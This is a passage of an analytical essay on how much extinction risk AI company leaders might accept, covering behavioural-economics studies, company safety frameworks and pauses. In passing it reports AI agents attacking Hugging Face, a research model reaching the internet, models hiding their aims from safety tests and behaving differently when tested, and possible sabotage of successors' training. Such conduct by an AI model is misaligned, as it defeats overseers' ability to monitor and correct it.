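The entrepreneurs considered themselves bigger risk-takers than the managers did, but the two groups behaved about the same in the risk test. They differed clearly only in the loss test, where the entrepreneurs would risk losing about €5.20 for an even chance of winning €6, and the managers about €4.90. Small differences in how the groups handled bets with unknown odds disappeared when the researchers controlled for factors such as age, education and income.

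The difference between entrepreneurs and managers in the loss test is statistically significant but tiny, at about 0.12 standard deviations. If you picked one of each at random, the entrepreneur would be less loss-averse only about 53% of the time.

Entrepreneurs were also less averse to losses in a second experiment, with 1,931 people and stakes 50 times as high. Offered an even chance of winning €300 or losing up to €350, entrepreneurs played safe an average of 2.7 times out of eight, managers 3.5 times and employees 3.7. The researchers also asked some participants what they would pay for a fancy bread tray, and others what they would sell one for. People usually want more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which is a sign of loss aversion. The selling price was twice the buying price among employees, 1.86 times among managers and 1.65 times among entrepreneurs.

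Koudstaal and colleagues used the high-stakes gambles to estimate how many times as much a loss counts as an equal gain. The median was 1.71 for entrepreneurs, 1.87 for managers and 1.82 for employees. If a loss counts λ times as much as a gain, the break-even chance of extinction is G/(G + λ), where G is the improvement if superintelligence works. For a world 25% better than today's, the break-even chance is 12.8% for the typical entrepreneur and 11.8% for the typical manager. Even if the difference in loss aversion carried over fully to extinction, it would change the break-even chance by about one percentage point. Expecting a world 50% better instead of 25% better would raise it by about ten points.

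Most of these entrepreneurs also ran businesses far smaller than OpenAI. About 43% employed at most one person, and only 1% employed more than 500. The owners of incorporated businesses, who are closer to the usual picture of a founder, took more risk than the managers and were less averse to losses. But compared with the 66 chief executives among the managers, these owners differed only in loss aversion.

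### Chinese chief executives

Holm, Opper and Nee (2013), in *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty*, tested people who ran larger firms. They recruited 700 chief executives of industrial companies in the Yangzi delta around Shanghai, most of them founders, and 200 other people from the same region. The companies had an average of 130 employees. Participants earned an average of ¥289 (about $42) in 25 minutes, which was half a day's income for the typical chief executive, so they had some reason to think about their choices.

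The chief executives were no more willing to take risks than the other participants. In one test, participants chose between a safer gamble that paid ¥300 or ¥240 and a riskier one that paid ¥580 or ¥15. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% to 100% over ten choices, and both groups switched to the riskier gamble at about the sixth. When the alternative was a certain sum, the chief executives were slightly more cautious than the others, but this difference disappeared after statistical controls. The two groups also didn't differ in their choices when the odds were unknown.

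The chief executives did differ from the control group when the result depended on other people. Before a general-knowledge quiz, participants could take a fixed payment for each correct answer or compete against three others, earning ¥50 per correct answer if they got the top score and ¥5 if they didn't. The chief executives chose to compete once the fixed payment fell to roughly ¥25, and the control group once it fell to about ¥21. Yet the chief executives were no more confident of winning, expecting on average that 48.1% of the other participants would beat them, compared with 48.9% in the control group. Holm and colleagues concluded that the chief executives liked competition for its own sake.

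A taste for beating rivals wouldn't make anyone press the only button in the world, because there would be no rivals to beat. In a race, it would act like enmity in the race model, giving a leader a reason to cut safety that is unrelated to the prize. The chief executives were also more willing to let a stranger, instead of a lottery, decide how much they got paid. That might make it easier for leaders to hold back together, though trusting a competitor with superintelligence is much harder than trusting a stranger with ¥580.

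### Overconfident chief executives

Overconfidence is harder to measure than dislike of risk, because a researcher has to know what the odds really were. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured it indirectly, using chief executives' share options. A chief executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so once the share price has risen far enough, it is prudent to cash in the options and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives who kept their options past that point as overconfident. They also checked whether these executives had good inside information, and found that keeping the options did not, on average, earn them more than selling and buying an index fund would have.

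In a 2005 study of 477 large American companies, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found that investment depended more on how much cash the company had when its chief executive was overconfident. Overconfident chief executives who think the market undervalues their company's shares are reluctant to sell new ones to pay for a project, so they rely more on the company's own cash. In 2008 Malmendier and Tate reported that the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. Investors seemed to notice the overconfidence, since the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.9% when an overconfident chief executive announced a deal, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives.

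Malmendier and Tate's results fit misplaced optimism better than enjoyment of risk, which might lead a chief executive to hold on to options but doesn't explain a reluctance to issue shares. The optimism also seems to be about one's own company. When Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 American entrepreneurs in the 1980s, 81% gave their own business at least a seven in ten chance of success, and a third said ten in ten. The entrepreneurs were less hopeful about businesses like theirs. That may be why Holm's chief executives seemed no more confident than other people when answering quiz questions.

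The head of an AI company who made the same mistake would underestimate the danger from their own models but not from a rival's. This can matter far more than the small differences in loss aversion. A leader with a strict limit of 1% who thinks their model carries a 0.5% risk of extinction will launch it. If the true risk is 5%, they have taken five times the risk they meant to allow, without any unusual appetite for risk. People's preference for betting on subjects they know well makes this worse, since it would give the leader another reason to trust their own estimate.

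### From a few euros to extinction

None of the laboratory experiments put more than a few hundred euros at stake. In the second Dutch experiment, participants had only about a one in 100 chance of receiving a €375 fee, and losses came out of that fee, so nobody could lose their own money.

The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 why people's choices about small bets are a poor guide to their choices about big ones. Suppose someone always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they are. If their only reason is that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money. Hardly anyone is that cautious. People must therefore have another reason for disliking small bets, probably loss aversion, and we have no reason to expect it to predict how they would treat a risk of human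 extinction.

Founders who lose a company can also start another, and investors may even count the experience in their favour, so risking bankruptcy can be quite sensible. Nobody could recover from extinction, and it would kill other people as well as the founder. These experiments measured what people do with their own winnings, so they don't show whether a founder who bets freely for themselves would be more careful with their children's lives. The experiments also used even chances of modest losses, whereas the button carries a smaller chance of losing everything.

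### What the public would accept

Even if the leaders' risk appetite could be measured reliably, it would need to be compared with other people's. If most people would accept a 1% chance of extinction to reach superintelligence, a leader who did so would not be unusually reckless. But no one appears to have published a survey of what chance of extinction a representative sample of the public, or of AI researchers, would accept in exchange for AI's benefits.

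The closest wording is in an informal web vote, *should we build asi*, which offers a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance that every human dies. In the utopia, all diseases are cured, people live as long as they want, and everyone is wealthier than the richest person today. Superintelligence gets built only if a majority votes yes. These details settle most of what Harris's story left open, but anyone who finds the website can vote, so the result wouldn't represent the public.

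Surveys of AI researchers usually ask how large the risk from AI is, not how much risk they would accept. A 2023 survey asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. It also reports a mean of 50.5% on a similar question among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, which shows how much the estimates depend on who is asked.

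The polls that followed Coxon's resignation in September 2026 mostly measured whether people believed AI could end human life or worried that it might. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether the end of all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. People who are concerned about the risk might still accept it.

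An online poll that Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September came closer to asking about a trade-off. According to Sputnik's *民调* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet, 43% of Americans would accept their country falling behind in AI for safer systems, while 37% would take risks to stay ahead. Asked about more advanced systems, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Opinion therefore leans towards caution, but a large minority would accept unspecified risks for unspecified benefits.

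Only one survey suggests how much risk people would accept. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. With a world population of eight billion, an annual extinction risk of about one in 53 million would produce the same number of expected deaths. By expert estimates, AI is at least 4,000 times more dangerous than flying. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compares this to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day.

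But the Australians could say they expect a high standard without giving anything up, because they weren't choosing between safer AI and an earlier cure for cancer. People who expect aeroplanes to be extremely safe also drive, although roads kill more than a million people a year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does examine how much extinction risk would be tolerable for faster growth, but like Jones's work, it does so from the perspective of an imaginary benevolent planner.

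A better survey would describe all five parts of the button and vary the risk between respondents, from one in a million up to 20%, to find the level at which most people would no longer press it. It should also ask whether the head of one company should be allowed to make the choice, since people might answer that very differently. Until someone runs such a survey, we won't know whether AI leaders are more willing to risk extinction than their customers are.

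### The most willing leader

Even if such a survey showed that the average AI leader was as cautious as the average citizen, it would offer limited reassurance, because only one leader has to press the button. If each of five leaders independently has a 20% chance of pressing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. It applies whenever several people could each take some action alone and each will do so if they think it would do more good than harm, even if none of them is selfish or reckless. Their judgements will differ, if only by chance, so the person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the action's value. The more people there are, the larger the biggest overestimate tends to be.

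Suppose pressing a button carries a true extinction risk of 10%, and five leaders would each refuse to press it if they thought the risk was above 4%. They don't know the true figure, so each estimates it, and about two-thirds of such estimates fall within a factor of three of the truth. Each leader then has about a 20% chance of estimating the risk at below 4%. The lowest of the five estimates will typically be about 2.8%, and the leader who made it will press the button, sincerely believing that the risk is acceptable.

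Something similar happened in nuclear physics in early 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep secret experiments suggesting that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, because he feared that Germany would use them. Several were willing to delay publication, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results, and the effort to keep the work secret failed.

The 67% figure holds only if the leaders decide independently, which is unrealistic. They read the same research, hire from the same small group of people and see similar behaviour in their models. Suppose this shared evidence is reassuring half the time and alarming the other half. Each leader has a 38% chance of pressing when it is reassuring and a 2% chance when it is alarming. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the leaders are now more likely to make the same choice.

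| How the five leaders decide | Chance that somebody presses |
|---|---|
| Independently | 67% |
| Partly on shared evidence, as above | 50% |
| Always the same way | 20% |

Leaders could make better decisions by talking to each other. If the five in the earlier example shared their estimates and all acted on the geometric average, their errors would partly cancel, and the chance of anyone pressing would fall from about 67% to about 3%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly recommend that people in this position compare notes, or defer to what the group would decide, before acting alone. If they can't talk, each can set a stricter limit than they would if nobody else had a button. In the example, bringing the chance of anyone pressing back to 20% would require each leader to refuse unless their estimate was below about 1.5%.

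Neither remedy works on a leader who disagrees about values. A leader who thinks a world of machines would be nearly as good as ours may accept the average estimate and go ahead anyway. Pooling estimates also fails if everyone has made the same mistake, which is likely when they have all learnt from the same people.

### Who gets to be a leader

The heads of AI companies are not a random sample of the people able to lead one, and this could raise the chance that at least one of them presses. Suppose half of the people able to lead one have a 5% chance of pressing and the other half have a 35% chance. Five leaders drawn at random would average 20%, and the chance that at least one presses would be 67%, both the same as before. If the cautious half never found companies, or leave them, all five leaders come from the other half and the chance rises to 88%.

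Some evidence suggests that founders differ from other people before they start a company. Holm and colleagues found no real difference between chief executives with more than 15 years in business and those with less than five, so the job probably didn't teach them to enjoy competition. Success can also select for gamblers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 founders make safe bets that double their money, and the other 100 stake everything on a one in 20 chance of multiplying it by 100. About five of the gamblers will win and own the five largest companies, even though nine founders in ten were careful. Boards may also have good reasons to want an overconfident chief executive. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh found in 2012 that companies led by one invested more in research and obtained more patents.

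But worry about AI doesn't always keep people out of the field. Christiano returned to OpenAI despite his fears, and the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started those companies partly because they distrusted the existing ones. Someone who thought AI was harmless would have had less reason to found a safety-minded lab.

So the selection may favour people who think AI is very dangerous in other hands and much less dangerous in their own. They needn't enjoy risk. Some of them may be right about their own abilities, but we would expect the overconfident chief executives in Malmendier and Tate's research to say the same thing.

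### Staff, money and permission

One objection is that no leader can build superintelligence alone. It takes hundreds of researchers, billions of dollars and a great deal of electricity, and any of the people who provide these could refuse. Suppose a leader who wants to go ahead also needs the board, the investors and the senior staff to agree, and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing. A leader's 20% chance of going ahead then falls to 2.5%, and the chance that at least one of five companies goes ahead falls from 67% to about 12%.

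That is a big reduction, but it depends on the three groups judging for themselves. People who think a company's work is too dangerous tend not to invest in the company or apply for a job there, so its backers are likely to agree with its leader. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't outvote him.

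A refusal also has to stop the work, and most don't, because a company can replace a researcher who resigns, as Coxon did, or an investor who pulls out. Many staff leaving at once would be harder to replace, but some might join a more willing rival and speed up its work.

Governments are better placed to say no, because a company can't simply replace them. But Amodei's call for a power to block training or releases implies that the American government can't easily stop either one now. Requiring more people to agree creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which one mistaken refusal can stop a safe project. If five bodies must all approve a safe project, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing, it goes ahead only about a third of the time, and people could lose years of medical progress.

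## What the companies' conduct shows

The leaders of frontier AI companies are all still building towards superintelligence, and no one with the power to stop them has yet made any of these companies give up on it. Leaders with very different attitudes to extinction could all behave this way, so their conduct doesn't show how they would answer the button question.

Three hypothetical leaders could all continue their companies' work for different reasons. Ana thinks the danger is small. She puts the chance that her company's work causes extinction at 0.1% and would accept up to 1%. Ben puts it at 20% and would accept up to 25%, so he is knowingly taking an enormous gamble. Cara also puts it at 20%, and would accept no more than 1% if nobody else could build superintelligence. But she believes the world would face a 30% risk from her rivals if she stopped, so she thinks she is cutting the risk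 by a third.

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. It works well when everyone can see the options, as when someone picks tea over coffee. It works badly here because the choice depends on what each leader privately believes about the risk and about rivals. New information could separate the three, though:

| What happens | Ana | Ben | Cara |
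|---|---|---|---|
| They learn that their own work carries a 5% risk | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| They learn that it carries a 28% risk | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| Every rival verifiably stops | Continues | Continues | Stops |

A 5% risk would be terrible news for Ana and a relief to Ben and Cara. (The table assumes that Cara's 30% stays the same. In reality, news that her own work was more dangerous would probably make her more worried about her rivals too.)

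No real leader has faced a test this clear-cut, so we have to look at what the companies have promised and what they have given up. A sacrifice for safety suggests that a leader takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that the leader would refuse the gamble once further precautions required too great a sacrifice. Ben, for example, would accept a 25% risk, but he might still spend a great deal on safety because he would prefer 10%.

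### Written rules for stopping

A leader could settle much of this question by writing down in advance how much risk would make them stop. All four companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what they will do if they find them. None of the versions below states what probability of extinction the company would tolerate.

| Company and version | What can hold a model back | Who decides | If rivals are less careful |
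|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | It reaches a "critical" ability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, though a board committee can overrule them | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it says so publicly |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | It is highly capable and lacks a strong safety argument, but only in certain competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The duty to delay can lapse |
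| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | It reaches a "critical capability level" without an adequate safety case | Internal councils | Google DeepMind may not adopt measures that others don't |
| xAI (August 2025) | It fails numerical tests before release, or poses an imminent threat | xAI, with a named owner for each risk | No stated exception |

OpenAI's framework comes closest to giving someone the button. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Those safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Ana and Ben could both sign that, because the person signing decides what counts as sufficient.

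xAI does publish numerical limits, but for test results. It aims to release a model only if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons, and lies less than half the time on a test of whether models stick to what they believe under pressure. These limits have the merit that anyone with the test can check them. But nobody knows how to convert a 49% rate of lying on a test, which would pass, into a chance of extinction.

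The companies mostly added the exceptions for rivals after making their original promises. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, had no such clause. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it might pause development if a model's abilities advanced faster than its safeguards. In February 2025, it added that its adoption of the measures might depend on what others did. Cara would want a clause like that, since a rule that made her stop while reckless rivals continued could increase the total risk. But the clause is equally useful to Ben, and if several companies have one, a single careless competitor can give them all a reason to relax their precautions.

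OpenAI's models have since reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI should have halted development at that point until it had specified strong enough safeguards. It paused some training and tightened its controls, so it may have complied. But OpenAI itself chose the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports.

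### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop, and its later changes are the best documented. In September 2023 it defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would need. It committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

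The pledge was never unconditional. By 2024 the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic publicly acknowledged the danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company would no longer bind itself in advance.

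Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) says that if one developer paused while others didn't, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". This is Cara's argument, and it may well be right, but Anthropic concedes in the same passage that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up its promise early because it expected the promise to become a problem, even though the purpose of such a promise is to stop a company from changing its mind when that happens.

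Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It must then delay until its own safety measures are as good as theirs. Neither rule requires a delay if the race is close and some rivals are careless. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which it made explicit in April 2026.

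The policy also has a special procedure for Cara's argument. If Anthropic decides that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies. A report under this procedure would be unusually good evidence, because Anthropic would have to defend something like Cara's 20% and 30%.

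Anthropic rates its current risks as low. In August it raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings can be consistent with Amodei's much larger estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because they cover existing models and his estimate is about where AI is heading.

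Anthropic also has to explain in each risk report whether the benefits justify the risks, which is the same question as in the button scenario. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic spent about four pages on the benefits of operating as a frontier AI company. Judging by the table of contents, the overall assessment and the decision on whether the risks were worth it took up less than a page.

### The European code

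The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, pushes companies to disclose more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

For each serious risk they identify, signatories must explain and justify how they decide whether it is acceptable. They normally do this by defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and they must leave a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, they must act to reduce it before going further, which can mean restricting or withdrawing the model.

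The code wouldn't force Ana, Ben and Cara to reveal their limits. Companies define the tiers by what a model can do, such as how much it would help a novice make a pathogen, and they don't have to add a probability. They must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but can do so in words instead of numbers. Regulators can reject an explanation as inadequate, which is a real improvement on a private promise, but the code sets no maximum chance of extinction for them to enforce.

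California's law counts an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as a catastrophe. Rules aimed at disasters of that size are worth having, but they may apply too late for a superintelligence, which could become dangerous before its developer released it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its duties in Europe and California, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

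### Pausing for two weeks

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026. In July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how staff lost access to a model that could work on a problem for a long time, after it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI used those failures to design new tests. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. *Managing frontier AI risk* recounts that the company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

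OpenAI also made it easier to stop training in future. Under the August rules, staff must pause the run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). By November OpenAI was training its frontier models offline. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and the company can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These triggers respond to things that have already gone wrong, so they aren't evidence of how OpenAI would treat a well-behaved model that its own researchers thought had a 5% chance of killing everyone.

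eWeek put the extra computing needed for safety monitoring at 20% during development, and OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors by pausing, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But OpenAI also had lawsuits, regulators and its reputation to worry about after such embarrassing incidents, so Altman could have ordered the same pauses without thinking about extinction.

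Pauses this short would also do little harm compared with what is at stake. On the assumption most favorable to Bostrom's surgery argument, superintelligence would prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that happen each day. A 12-day delay would then mean about two million more deaths, or one person in 4,000. The delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points. Ben and Cara, who both put the risk at 20%, would need only a tiny reduction to favor the delay. Even Ana, who puts it at 0.1%, might agree if the pause removed more than a quarter of that risk.

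Anthropic reported delaying a training run by six weeks, which is a slightly better test. By the same arithmetic, the delay would lead to about seven million deaths, so to be worthwhile it would have to cut the risk by about 0.09 percentage points, which is nearly all the risk that Ana sees. If Amodei weighed the delay this way and chose it for safety alone, he is probably not like Ana. But delaying one company's training run may not delay superintelligence if others carry on. The main cost may then be commercial, and we would still have to guess how much money he would give up for how much safety.

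### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted the embedded evaluators that Amodei called for in September. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

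Letting in outside evaluators is a more informative sacrifice than a short pause, because a leader who was playing down the danger in public would be taking a serious risk by letting them compare those statements with what staff say in private. The evaluators might also notice if the company's estimates changed whenever a launch was due. But they only check and report, and the company still decides whether to stop. Ben could welcome them, since the only thing he is hiding is that he finds a 20% risk acceptable, and nobody has required him to state a limit.

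In the second part of his essay on pacing, published in November, Amodei proposed laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He also said it had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In the summer, for example, Anthropic decided not to release a model it called "Model 2", which was apparently more powerful than anything it was selling. According to Axios, the company wasn't slowing development broadly.

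Holding a model back protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it protects less against a model that turns against its developers. Anthropic says in its policy that, in the near term, AI sabotage is most likely to happen at AI companies, because models there could interfere with how their successors are trained and with the evidence about whether they are safe.

### Crossing the threshold

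On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's wording had changed over the previous two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

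The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, plausibly caused by AI's own contribution to research. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain, because it would contain two years' progress. Anthropic does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, meets the threshold by itself.

METR had already questioned the company's earlier account. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the full report, thought the public version understated the acceleration and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The disagreement was small, but without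 METR's access the public wouldn't have known how close the judgment was.

Anthropic does not have to stop if it meets the threshold. It plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to search the records for threats, do ambitious research on security, and test its models' alignment more systematically. It must also get an outside review of its progress. It recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, including strong arguments that neither insiders nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe, but says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone.

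Anthropic's rule about delaying when it is ahead requires both a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic expects models that would meet the first condition, but the second is hard to imagine with OpenAI so close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter.

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and the company was still committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If it had reached the threshold without them, it would have had to stop. We don't know whether it would have failed that test. But reaching the threshold, which once could have led to a halt, now leads to more monitoring and reports. Anthropic made this change less than nine months before it needed the rule.

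### What Anthropic tells investors

A company can face expensive lawsuits if it misleads people who buy its shares, so its prospectus is a useful check on its speeches. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share this concern. Neither Nolan nor Mowshowitz mentions the prospectus giving any probability.

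The risk section of Anthropic's IPO prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) gives its length as 93 of 335 pages. The length is poor evidence of fear, because lawyers have good reason to list anything that might go wrong, and most of these pages are about ordinary matters such as keeping staff. Mowshowitz found existential risk mentioned only briefly, and thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

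Some of the details are more worrying than the word "existential". Anthropic says its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques by hiding their aims or behaviour, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline". This threatens any rule for stopping that depends on testing. Ana would stop if she learned that the risk was 5%, but if her tests get worse as her models get more dangerous, she may still believe it is 0.1%.

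Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Shareholders can't lose more money than they paid for their shares, however many people an accident kills, so most of the loss would fall on people who own no shares. Anthropic's structure is partly an answer to this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside investors couldn't easily force them to go faster or stop. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

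Anthropic's spending shows that it is preparing to keep growing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. In the same quarter, it spent $5 billion on computing power at short notice, which costs much more than booking ahead. Amodei called for a slowdown in the last month of that quarter.

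Much of this computing power will serve customers instead of training new models, so the spending doesn't prove that his call was insincere, but it does make stopping harder. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but a company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computers has a strong motive not to reach that conclusion. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. In September, Amodei had written that developers must pursue this kind of self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

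All this fits Cara, but it would also fit Ben if he expected the calls for a joint slowdown to fail.

### Reactors and airliners

Other dangerous industries do write down how much risk they will tolerate. American nuclear regulators use a guideline of one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core, and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radiation. British regulators also set targets for deaths. Their basic limit for an accident that kills at least 100 people is a one in 100,000 chance per year at each site, and they aim for one in ten million.

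Aviation regulators set a limit on the total risk from faults in an aircraft's systems, then divide it among the possible faults. In the past, airliners had about one serious accident for every million hours of flight, and system faults caused roughly a tenth of those. Regulators therefore set a target of one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible faults that could destroy it, so they limited the probability of each to one in a billion per hour. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can bring the aircraft down.

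These limits become extremely strict when applied to extinction. If the tolerable probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, Britain's basic limit of one in 100,000 for 100 deaths would become one in eight trillion for eight billion. Compton's reported figure of three in a million is 24 million times higher. Nobody could show that an AI system met such a limit, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far larger than the limit.

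The bigger difference is that engineers can learn from accidents. The world's nuclear plants have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactors. That is one for every 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American guideline. The industry changed its designs and calculations in response to the accidents. Aircraft makers can also test a valve thousands of times and work out how often it sticks. An AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates, and it may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

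In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. But OpenAI called that an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

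A numerical limit on risk could make things worse if AI companies calculated the risk themselves. A company required to stay below one in a million could choose assumptions that produced a low enough number. Nuclear and aviation limits work partly because a regulator who doesn't profit from the reactor or the aircraft checks the calculation and can refuse a licence.

AI companies could still follow aviation regulators by first setting a total acceptable risk and then dividing it among their training runs. Ana, Ben and Cara would have to write down three different totals, or explain why they wouldn't.
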